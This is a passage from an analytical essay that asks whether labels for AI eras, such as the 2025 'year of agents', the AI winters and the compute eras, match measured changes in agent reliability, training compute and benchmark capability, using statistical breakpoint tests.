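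In his review of 19 December 2025, Karpathy called Claude Code the first convincing demonstration of an agent but didn't mention any recent jump. In February 2026 he wrote, in a post that Willison also quotes, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Either he hadn't yet noticed the change when he wrote the review, or its importance became clear only as people used the agents.

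These accounts are weaker as evidence than their number suggests. Willison collected several of them on a page devoted to the November inflection, which is unlikely to include people who noticed no change. The details also vary. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, pairs Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2, as Willison did in January, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.2 until December. Lawson can't tell whether Opus 4.5, reinforcement learning or the design of Claude Code made the difference.

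Fowler and Willison both point out that programmers had free time over the Christmas break to try the new tools, which may also help explain the timing. Some of the jump they experienced may have come from learning to use what the models could already do. Willison also remembers getting carried away with his holiday projects. He later described one, a version of JavaScript written in Python, as buggy, slow and insecure, and he has quietly retired many of the others.

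Even so, former sceptics had little reason to exaggerate, and they reported changes in what they did as well as what they thought. The simplest explanation is that the agents improved substantially during the autumn and the holidays made the improvement look more sudden than it was.

### How small improvements add up over many steps

A small improvement in the reliability of each step could have a large effect on whether a model completes a long task. Willison says that a coding agent needs a model that can call tools reliably "dozens if not hundreds of times" in one task. If every step has to succeed and each does so with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

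| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the success rate on a 20-step task. On a 100-step task, it raises the success rate from almost zero to more than a third.

The success rate still rises smoothly, though steeply. At 96%, 97% and 98% per step, the 20-step task succeeds 44%, 54% and 67% of the time. The line that Willison describes comes from comparing the agent with doing the work by hand. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand, while instructing an agent and reviewing its work takes 20. If the agent fails, the programmer needs another 40 minutes to find out why, then 60 to do the task by hand. With a success rate of 36%, using the agent takes 84 minutes on average, which is longer than working by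 hand. With a success rate of 82%, it takes 38. The break-even point is 60%, and a programmer whose agent passes it has good reason to change habits within days, even if the agent improved gradually.

The formula unrealistically assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the agent never recovers from an error. Coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and try again. If an agent makes mistakes on 5% of its steps but catches and repairs four-fifths of them, 1% of its steps fail permanently, and it completes the 20-step task 82% of the time. Better recovery could have the same effect as better first attempts, and recovery is among the skills Karpathy says RLVR teaches.

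Independence also fails in the other direction, because an agent that misunderstands the request at the start may do every later step competently and still deliver the wrong thing. If all steps were equally reliable, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates, which is not what METR found for GPT-5. The arithmetic explains how small improvements could produce a threshold, but it can't confirm that they did in November 2025, since nobody has published the agents' reliability per step before and after.

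### Labels as a guide for newcomers

A label can also be useful because it is short. Someone who began learning about language models in 2026 faced several years of papers and products, most of them obsolete. That person could at least use Raschka's entry for 2025, "RLVR + GRPO", to work out which training method to study first. Guo drew up his chapters for startup founders taking a six-week course on language models.

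The best labels let a reader infer several things from one phrase. Someone told that a product is a reasoning model can expect it to be slower and more expensive per answer than a similar model that doesn't write out its steps, better at mathematics and code, and probably adjustable. Mollick's labels are useful because they describe a change in how he works with AI. He explains in One Useful Thing that in the era of chatbots he would have guided an AI through each chart for his post, one step at a time. In the era of agents, he gave a few sentences of suggestions and let the software do the research, graphics and citations.

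Brevity has a cost, which Karpathy's own list illustrates. Only one of his six changes is a method of training. Another is a change in understanding, as he came to see the abilities of language models as "jagged", brilliant near tasks that a program can check and oddly poor elsewhere. The other four concern products and how people use them:

- The code editor Cursor combined many calls to a model behind one interface, with a control for how much the software does on its own.
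- Claude Code ran on the user's own computer, with access to the user's files, while OpenAI had concentrated on agents in the cloud.
- "Vibe coding", Karpathy's own coinage, allowed people to build programs by describing them in English and ignoring the code.
- Google's image model Nano Banana hinted at a future in which models answer with pictures and diagrams instead of text.

A newcomer who read only "the year of RLVR" would miss most of this.

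A label's usefulness is also weaker evidence of a real change than the arguments about training and reliability. Mollick uses his two eras to tell readers how to work with AI, yet in the same post he calls the gains in METR's time horizon "startlingly regular". A label can help people even if it divides a smooth trend at a convenient point, just as "teenager" is a useful word although people don't change abruptly when they turn thirteen.

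### Methods older than their year

Critics can object that hardly anything in the labels for 2025 was new. Prompts that spell out intermediate steps were known to work by 2022. That year, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method that trains a language model on its own worked solutions when they reach the right answer. Outside language, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing itself, using only the rules and the games' results, which a program can check perfectly. The coding agent pattern also predates 2025, since Willison first saw it in early 2023, in a ChatGPT feature that wrote and ran Python code.

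Defenders of the labels reply that a label dates a technique's wide adoption, not its invention. Karpathy dates the whole training recipe this way. He places RLHF at about 2022, when OpenAI used it to train the models behind ChatGPT, although researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had described learning from human preferences in 2017. He calls o1 the first demonstration of RLVR but places the "obvious point of inflection" at o3, in early 2025, when users could feel the difference. Raschka's list also dates LoRA by adoption, as does Willison's heading for MCP. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. In May 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral added support for it to their developer platforms within eight days of each other.

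The reply is reasonable because historians of technology routinely separate an invention from its spread, and because the older work on reasoning lacked something the models of 2025 had. Prompting for intermediate steps involved no training, AlphaZero involved no language, and STaR was a research experiment rather than a stage in how every major company built its products.

But the spread of reasoning models can't by itself show that progress sped up, because developers can all adopt a method in the same year without capability growing any faster than before. A defender who dates labels by adoption also has to say whose adoption counts. Developers' release dates are enough to place reasoning models in 2025, but "the year of agents" is usually a claim about how many people used agents, which release dates can't establish.

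## The case that labels divide gradual change

It is too early to judge the labels for 2025. Even Karpathy, who argues that training changed that year, prefers the phrase "decade of agents". People who think that labels mostly divide gradual change into convenient periods have better evidence from older labels, which researchers have had time to check.

### The "first AI winter"

In the usual story, AI had a golden age in the 1960s, and then funding and confidence collapsed between about 1974 and 1980. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a 2018 white paper by Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues for a British robotics network, dates the "first winter" to those years, as does Wikipedia. The historian Thomas Haigh tested the story in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM (Association for Computing Machinery).

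Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, which circulated news and research abstracts. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. Membership reached 3,500 by mid-1978, during what should have been the worst years of the AI winter. It grew about 23% a year over that period, slightly faster than in the four years before 1973.

Haigh's comparison of SIGART with the ACM shows that the ACM's growth explains only part of SIGART's. The ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. His figures imply that the share in 1969 was roughly one in forty at most.

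He also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words appear in a large collection of scanned books, to track the phrase "artificial intelligence". Mentions rose steadily from 1970 to 1980, although they had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, in the middle of the supposed golden age.

Haigh explains the mistake by looking at who lost money and who wrote the histories. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Congress then barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants. Any slowdown hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and their researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. At the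 main international AI conference in 1977, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and people from Simon's academic lineage gave six of the nine invited papers. The nearly 1,000 registrants were a much broader group.

The British part of the story also has a narrow origin. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that attacked the idea of a general science of machine intelligence. According to Haigh, the Science Research Council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. Haigh finds it unclear how, or even whether, the report set off an international collapse.

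Haigh's figures have limits. Membership in a special interest group is a sign of interest, and it could rise while grants shrank and programs failed to work. Books that mention artificial intelligence include books attacking it, several of which came out in this period. An American membership list also can't show what happened to researchers in Britain.

The comparison with the ACM may also make AI's growth look more impressive than it was. Haigh reports in a later column that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in one year around 1970 and 15,121 in 1980–81. The number grew by about 20% a year, close to SIGART's average of 21% from 1969 to 1978, so AI was growing about as fast as the supply of young computer scientists. That makes SIGART's growth less remarkable, though it still doesn't look like a winter.

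If "winter" was always about funding, as a defender of the label could argue, then it describes government money at a few institutions and tells us little about the field as a whole. Haigh doesn't deny that particular laboratories suffered. But the dates fit badly even for funding. Andreu Perez and colleagues attribute the winter to four setbacks: DARPA's withdrawal from speech recognition, the failure of machine translation, the abandonment of early neural networks and the Lighthill report. American money for machine translation had dried up after a damning official report in 1966, and Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critique of neural networks in 1969. Both events fall within what their white paper calls AI's first spring.

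### The winter of the late 1980s

Haigh does accept the winter that began in the late 1980s. His *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, describes how it followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The most famous, XCON, turned customers' orders for the computer maker DEC into working configurations, using 480 rules in its initial release. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Other companies found that they had to hire new experts for software meant to replace experts, and few could afford to. DARPA had abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987.

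This time the decline is visible in books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" peaked in the late 1980s, fell sharply in the 1990s, and in 2010 were below a third of the peak and still falling. Haigh's use of the book data strengthens his case, because the data count against one winter and support the other. A measure that always rises would have counted against every label he tested.

The phrase "AI winter" also comes from this later episode. At a 1984 conference, Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case, which he considered unlikely, in which startups failed, companies lost interest and researchers renamed their projects. He said some people already called this prospect the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. In the slides for a 2023 talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh writes that all of it had happened by 1989. People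 were therefore using the label before the downturn it came to describe, and others later extended it back to the 1970s. A sentence about "the first AI winter" is a narrative sentence in Danto's sense, because nobody in 1975 could have known that there would be a second.

The evidence for even the better-supported winter is mixed. Haigh gives no SIGART membership figures for the years after 1987, so he hasn't applied his main test to this winter. In 1988 an ACM task force named AI and robotics among nine core areas of computer science, and a 1991 model curriculum recommended nine lecture hours on them for every student. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Neural network researchers kept working but called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition, so the fall in mentions of "artificial intelligence" overstates the decline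 in work that people would now call AI.

Sources also disagree about when this winter ended. Wikipedia and the white paper end it in 1993, whereas Haigh describes a slump of two decades. The white paper's next season starts in 1997, so the years in between belong to no season.

### Where published histories draw their lines

Three recent works suggest that people who divide history for different purposes often put the boundaries in different places. If history had obvious breaks, those boundaries should be similar.

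*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) uses a scheme borrowed from geology to divide AI since 1943 into five eras, with names such as Paleozoic and Mesozoic, and the era since 2017 into four epochs. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses periods to compare older AI tools with newer ones, in a study of how natural scientists use AI that covers 41.3 million papers. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) sorts 257,000 papers into five-year windows instead of choosing eras.

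| History | Periods | What the boundaries rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Andreu Perez and colleagues | 1956–1974, 1974–1980, 1980–1987, 1987–1993, 1997–2000, 2000 onward | Funding and mood |
| Baciak and colleagues | 1943–1956, 1956–1986, 1986–2012, 2012–2017, 2017 onward | The Dartmouth conference, the collapse of expert systems, the image-recognition network AlexNet, the transformer design behind today's language models |
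| Hao and colleagues | 1980–2014, 2015–2022, 2023 onward | Backpropagation (a way to train neural networks), the very deep network ResNet, ChatGPT |
| Belfiore and colleagues | 1990–1994 and so on to 2015–2019, then 2020–2022 | Fixed in advance |

The white paper organises its eras around the winters, but neither of the other two sets of eras uses them as boundaries. Baciak and colleagues place one winter inside their second era and one inside their third. They end the second era with the collapse of expert systems in 1986, whereas in the white paper the expert-system boom lasts until 1987. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, begins in 2012 for Baciak and colleagues and in 2015 for Hao and colleagues. Both dates are defensible because each refers to a well-known network, but they depend on which network is chosen, and neither work derives its date from a measured change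 in the field.

Baciak and colleagues do propose a measurement. Their theory comes from biology, where "punctuated equilibrium" means that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. To find such a moment in AI, they would take the share *p* of use that goes to each combination of system and setting, and calculate the entropy of the shares:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy (*H*) is zero if one combination accounts for all use, and 1.39 if four account for a quarter each. A transition occurs when *H* rises faster than a critical rate. The paper describes ChatGPT's launch and DeepSeek's R1 as far exceeding that rate, but it never calculates *H* for any date or gives the rate a value, leaving the calibration to future work.

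The formula would also miss some of the changes it is meant to find. Suppose ten systems each have a tenth of the market, which makes *H* 2.30. A new product then takes 91% and leaves nine rivals with 1% each. *H* falls to 0.50, even though the new system has made all the others subordinate, which is how the paper describes a transition. The boundaries in the table therefore depend on which famous events were chosen, and the choice varies within the paper. The abstract gives DeepSeek's R1 as the latest event to start an epoch, but the main text uses OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier.

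Hao and colleagues make no comparable claim about the nature of progress, but they find that the use of AI in natural science grew faster in each successive era. This doesn't confirm the eras, because a growth rate that rose by the same small amount every year would also have a higher average in each later period, wherever someone drew the lines. Their first era also starts in 1980, when their data start.

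Belfiore and colleagues provide the best evidence for overlap. They used software to group topics that tend to appear in the same papers, then scored each group on how well developed it was and how strongly it was linked to the rest of the field. They call a group a "motor" theme if it is above average on both. In every window after 1990–1994, at least two of the eight themes they followed were motor themes. From 2005 to 2009, for example, the motor themes were data mining, genetic algorithms and robots. A single label for those years would leave out two of the three.

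Their results also include an earlier age of agents. A cluster around reasoning and "multiagent systems" was a motor theme from 1995 to 2004 and then dropped out of the results. Those agents were not built on language models, but a reviewer in 2000 could reasonably have announced their era. The study found papers by searching for phrases such as "deep learning" and "machine learning", which favours work that used those names, and its five-year windows can't date a change precisely. Still, expert systems were in decline in all seven windows, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an old approach vanishes when a new era starts.

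### The eras of training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, offers a cleaner test because researchers can estimate it for systems built decades apart. Several groups have divided its history into eras, and the boundaries between those eras shifted as the data improved.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, used 15 systems and found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Over the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, compute doubled 18 times, an increase of about 300,000-fold.

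OpenAI "roughly" saw four eras in its graph. Before 2012, few researchers trained models on graphics processors (GPUs). From 2012 to 2014 most results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 large results used 10 to 100. From 2016, new methods and specialised chips again raised the limit on how much computing power a training run could use. These were real changes in how people trained models, but OpenAI fitted a single growth rate to the whole period from 2012 onward, so the last three eras fall on one straight line on a logarithmic graph.

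In 2019 OpenAI extended its compute data back to 1959 and described two eras. Compute doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. The AI winters had little visible effect on the trend, but this is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Chips were improving at about the same pace, so a laboratory with a flat budget could have stayed on the trend by buying new computers.

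Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 systems. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute, and the slope of such a line gives the doubling time in months:

$$T=\frac{12\log_{10}2}{b}$$

Here *b* is the number of factors of ten by which compute grows each year. A slope of 0.63, for instance, gives 5.7 months. The result was three eras:

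| Era | Start | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deep-learning | 1952 | 21.3 months |
| Deep learning | About 2010 | 5.7 months |
| Large-scale | Late 2015 | 9.9 months for the largest models; the rest continued at the earlier rate |

The change of pace around 2010 is robust, but its exact date is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues found no jump at the boundary, and moving the start of the deep learning era to 2012 barely changed the doubling time. They preferred 2010 because AlexNet, the usual landmark, had few new features. Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs by 2006, and by 2010 some networks were about as deep as AlexNet. Specialists in speech recognition were also starting to accept deep learning before AlexNet won its image-recognition contest in 2012.

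The boundary in late 2015 is much less secure. Sevilla and colleagues first decided by eye which systems belonged to the large-scale group. They then set a cut-off that reproduced this choice, requiring a system's compute to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. Lower cut-offs gave similar growth rates, but the researchers acknowledged that about a dozen systems could reasonably go in either group and wrote that they were "not confident" in the distinction between the two.

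The split affects how to interpret OpenAI's result. For the period OpenAI had covered, Sevilla and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time, 3.7 months for all models together. It rose to 5.7 months when they extended the data to 2022. Either growth had slowed after 2017, or a few expensive projects such as AlphaGo had exceeded an otherwise steady trend and made the earlier growth look faster. They favoured the second explanation, partly because companies had begun to spend far more on such projects. In either case, nobody could have seen the difference in 2018, with 15 systems and no later years to compare.

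Two years later, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) continued the project with about three times as many estimates. Training compute for notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, doubling every 5.9 months. Epoch AI fitted both steady growth and alternatives that allowed a break to 1,000 random resamplings of the data. A sudden acceleration did better than steady growth in only 42% of them, so the data gave no firm reason to add another era after 2010.

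For the largest models, Epoch AI dropped its earlier selection rule and used those that ranked among the ten largest at release. A trend with a break fit these models better, but the break was a slowdown around 2018 rather than the start of a new trend in 2015. The date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from September 2014 to June 2020 if the fit allows a jump in level as well as a change in growth. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also lowers the estimated growth after the break from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

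Many reviewers start an era with ChatGPT and GPT-4, which arrived in the middle of this data, but there was no corresponding jump in compute. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of four to five times a year predicts between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the growth rate was based partly on models released after GPT-3. With only the earlier data, Epoch AI would have used rates of roughly three to seven times a year, giving a forecast of about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵.

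The latest figures continue the same trend. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth for notable models at 4.4 times a year since 2010, a doubling time of about 5.6 months. A page Epoch AI updated in November 2026 puts growth for the leading language models at five times a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), a doubling time of about five months. These numbers alone give no reason to divide the years since 2020 into periods of chatbots, reasoning models and agents.

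Steady growth in compute matters because compute drives much of the progress in AI. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to larger scale. But compute is an input, and the total can grow steadily while developers change how they use it. That may have happened in 2025, when, according to Karpathy, laboratories moved computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The compute record is therefore strong evidence against labels that imply a sudden increase in effort. It is much weaker evidence about labels for a new method, which have to be checked against what the models could do.

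## Does measured capability change pace where the labels say?

If a label marks a real change in what models can do, a graph of their scores should bend near the label's date. People easily find bends in short, noisy series, so analysts need a rule for deciding whether the data support a bend.

### Fitting one line or two

An analyst first fits a single straight line to the scores of the leading models over time. The analyst then fits two lines that join at a breakpoint, trying many breakpoint dates and keeping the one that brings the lines closest to the data. The usual measure of closeness is the residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

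Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can lie end to end and form a single line. A lower RSS is therefore no evidence of a break unless it is low enough to justify the extra freedom. A common rule for this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC}=n\ln(\text{RSS}/n)+k\ln n$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of points and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in the fit. The fit with the lower BIC is preferred. A single line has two parameters, its starting level and its slope. Two joined lines have four, because they add a second slope and the date of the break.

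Here is the calculation for 12 models:

| Fit | *k* | RSS | *n* ln(RSS/*n*) | *k* ln *n* | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 40 | 14.45 | 4.97 | 19.4 |
| Two lines, much closer fit | 4 | 20 | 6.13 | 9.94 | 16.1 |
| Two lines, slightly closer fit | 4 | 28 | 10.17 | 9.94 | 20.1 |

With 12 points, the two-line model is preferred only if it cuts the RSS by more than about 34%. Halving the RSS from 40 to 20 is enough, but reducing it to 28 is not, because that is only a 30% improvement.

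The gap between two BIC values also gives approximate odds. In the example the gap is about 3.3, and e raised to half of that is about 5. Someone who began undecided should therefore favour the break by roughly 5 to 1, while someone who began at 4 to 1 against it would end up only slightly in favour.

### How false breaks arise

BIC counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, but an analyst who tries thousands of dates has many chances to find one that happens to fit the noise. If 20 candidate dates were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one. Real candidate dates overlap heavily, since moving the break by a week changes little, so the increase in false alarms is smaller than that but still large. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated corrected thresholds in 1993. At the 5% level, the test statistic for a change in one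 coefficient has to exceed 3.84 if the date is fixed in advance, but roughly 8.7 if the date may fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the data.

A second problem is that the BIC formula above assumes independent errors, so one model scoring above the trend line would not help predict whether the next one does. But developers build on earlier models, so a lucky gain carries over to later ones and the index drifts. Suppose an index rises by 2.5 points a quarter on average, with independent surprises that have a standard deviation of 2.5. Annual gains then average 10 points, and two neighbouring years will differ by seven points or more about a third of the time, even though the process has not changed.

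In 2015 Matthias Mauch and colleagues analysed about 17,000 songs from the American charts and reported three musical revolutions, around 1964, 1983 and 1991. Their significance test compared the real history with randomly shuffled copies. The literary scholar Ted Underwood objected that shuffling destroys gradual trends as well as sudden changes, so music that changed at a steady pace could also pass the test.

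Software can also report breaks simply because the user requested them. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, sorted about 253,000 Reddit posts and comments about AI from education forums into 17 themes and looked for breaks in each theme's monthly share. One algorithm, PELT, determines the number of breaks itself, and it found none at any setting they tried. Two others require the user to specify the number. They returned July 2024 when one break was requested. Requesting two added September 2023, requesting three added December 2024, and requesting five added April 2023 and February 2024.

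Yüce and colleagues chose two breaks and named the resulting periods "Detection crisis", "Enforcement surge" and "Practical turn". They left out December 2024 because they judged it a seasonal spike in one theme. They also acknowledge, based on PELT's result, that the changes were gradual. Their names may describe the discussion well, but the data didn't determine the number of periods.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this kind of search finds a false acceleration in AI capability. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which progress never sped up, then ran their own break-finding procedure on them. The procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The researchers recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations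 for further investigation.

### The break of April 2024

Ho and colleagues then ran the procedure on real scores for 179 models. It placed a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. Their threshold for detecting an acceleration was a factor of two, which this result narrowly missed.

Epoch AI reached almost the same result with data up to December 2025. For this analysis it extended the ECI back to December 2021 and kept only the 17 models that set a new record when they came out. It tried 5,000 break dates, and the best was 8 April 2024.

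| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| ECI points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The single line has a BIC of 50.4, and the two joined lines have a BIC of 47.0, where lower is better. These figures imply that adding the second line cut the residual sum of squares by about 40%. With 17 points, a 28% cut would have been enough to favour the two lines. Epoch AI calculates the odds in favour of the break as 5.7 to 1, without allowing for the search for a break. When the researchers resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines had the lower BIC about 80% of the time.

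That is respectable evidence for a faster pace, but it depends on few models. Only six of the 17 came out before the break, and the index scores the oldest of them very imprecisely. The two analyses also support each other less than their matching dates suggest, because the ECI uses Ho and colleagues' method and both draw on the same collection of benchmark results.

Time horizons, which come from different tests, also grew faster after 2024. Kwa and colleagues had already suspected that the doubling time fell from about seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speed-up. Estimates of when the acceleration began are less consistent. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's data and placed it in October 2024. In an informal reanalysis of the same measure, a random fifth of the models was repeatedly removed and the lines refitted. Half of the resulting break dates fell between February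 and May 2024, but one in twenty fell at or before the start of 2023.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

An analyst can avoid some of the problems with BIC by testing how well each curve predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with four measures of capability and eight curves. One of the curves divides models by type instead of by date, so it directly tests the label "reasoning models".

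| Curve | Formula for the score at time *t* | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | Progress keeps the same pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line or two, whichever BIC prefers | The pace may change on one date |
| Log-augmented | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
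| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with *p* above 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | The pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | The score becomes infinite on a finite date |

The researchers began with a short early stretch of each series, fitted every curve to it and compared the predictions with later scores. They then added one observation to the stretch and repeated the process until the data ran out. The first stretch for the ECI ended in June 2024, and the one for the time horizon in January 2024. They scored each curve by its root mean square error over *N* predictions:

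$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Here *y* is the actual score and *ŷ* the predicted one. A curve with extra parameters gains nothing from fitting the noise in the early data, because that noise won't recur in the later data. The researchers also decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, so they couldn't later pick a period that favoured a particular curve.

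| Measure | What it covers | Best curve |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Reasoning split |
| METR time horizon, on a log scale | Mostly software tasks | Reasoning split |
| Combined maths index | Several mathematics benchmarks, from school competitions to FrontierMath | Reasoning split |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code | Single line |

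On the first three measures, reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. This broad result held under four ways of preparing the data. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day, and one of these drew straight lines between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress.

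This is better evidence for the label than the April 2024 break, but several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split. Epoch AI tested whether a different curve would predict best after removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data. It concludes that the data aren't enough to determine a precise growth rate. The problem is greater for period labels, because a quadratic or exponential curve speeds up continuously and has no boundary between periods. The data are therefore strong evidence for acceleration over a constant pace, but only weak evidence for a division between two kinds of model.

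The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. In June 2024 nobody outside the laboratories could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because no company had released one. The name also covers three changes that Epoch AI notes happened within a few months: developers made more use of reinforcement learning, spent more computation on each answer and released models that wrote out their reasoning. It isn't possible to separate the effects of these changes using the scores.

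WeirdML is the exception, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. The WeirdML record also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a real break. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Showing that AI in general sped up would require similar data on work such as writing or legal advice.

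### Whether the break came before reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break of 8 April. Even the 90% interval for the break ends 24 days before the release, so the acceleration seems to have begun before the release of the new kind of model that might have caused it.

But the method can place a break too early because its two lines have to meet, so the fit can't represent a sudden jump in level. Reasoning models did bring a jump. On Epoch AI's trend lines from September 2026, they started about 4.7 points above other models and then gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other line around February 2024, seven months before any of its models existed. A fit that forces the lines to meet would place the break between that crossing and the actual jump in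 September 2024, so a break in April is about what one would expect.

A dating error may also have pulled the April break towards the spring. The data behind that break give Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date of May 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists a May version of the model with a score of 127.2 and a September version with 132.7. The earlier analysis therefore seems to have dated the September version's score four months early.

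A cleaner test leaves reasoning models out altogether. If they caused the whole acceleration, ordinary models should have kept their old pace. The same September 2026 table allows a rough check, using three models that each set a record among non-reasoning models:

| Period | Gain in ECI points | Days | Points a year | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) to GPT-4 Turbo (9 April 2024) | 127.61 − 126.19 = 1.42 | 392 | 1.3 | −6.6 to 7.5 |
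| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) | 137.63 − 127.61 = 10.02 | 324 | 11.3 | 6.9 to 18.5 |

Each annual rate is the gain divided by the number of days and multiplied by 365. Non-reasoning models apparently went from barely improving to improving nearly as fast as reasoning models. Epoch AI's average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models doesn't show this change. GPT-4 is about three points above that trend line, GPT-4 Turbo two below it and GPT-4.5 two above, which fits an upward curve.

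The uncertainty is large, with 90% intervals of 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4, 123.0 to 128.8 for GPT-4 Turbo and 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5. The last column of the table combines the ends of these intervals in the least favourable way, and the two resulting ranges just overlap. If the errors are independent, the ranges shrink to roughly −4 to 6 and 8 to 17 and no longer overlap.

The slow first period also depends heavily on the original GPT-4's score. OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and the updated version scores 121.9 on the index, more than four points below the original. Measured from the June version, the gain to GPT-4 Turbo is 6.9 points a year instead of 1.3. Progress would still accelerate to 11.3 points a year, but much less sharply.

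Models from mid-2024 help date the change in pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, set a record of 130.0 for non-reasoning models. The September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro raised it to 132.7 just 12 days after o1-preview came out, too soon for Google to have copied OpenAI's method from the release. Scores were already rising by 11 points a year between GPT-4 Turbo and that version of Gemini. METR's figures also show an early jump in time horizon, from about 7 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo to 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

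The acceleration therefore probably had two parts. Ordinary models began to improve faster in the spring or summer of 2024, and in September reasoning models brought a jump in capability and a faster pace of improvement. The September change fits a label that dates reasoning models by their first release. Calling 2025 "the year of reasoning" fits less well, because the frontier was already moving at its new pace before 2025 began.

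### Other explanations for the acceleration

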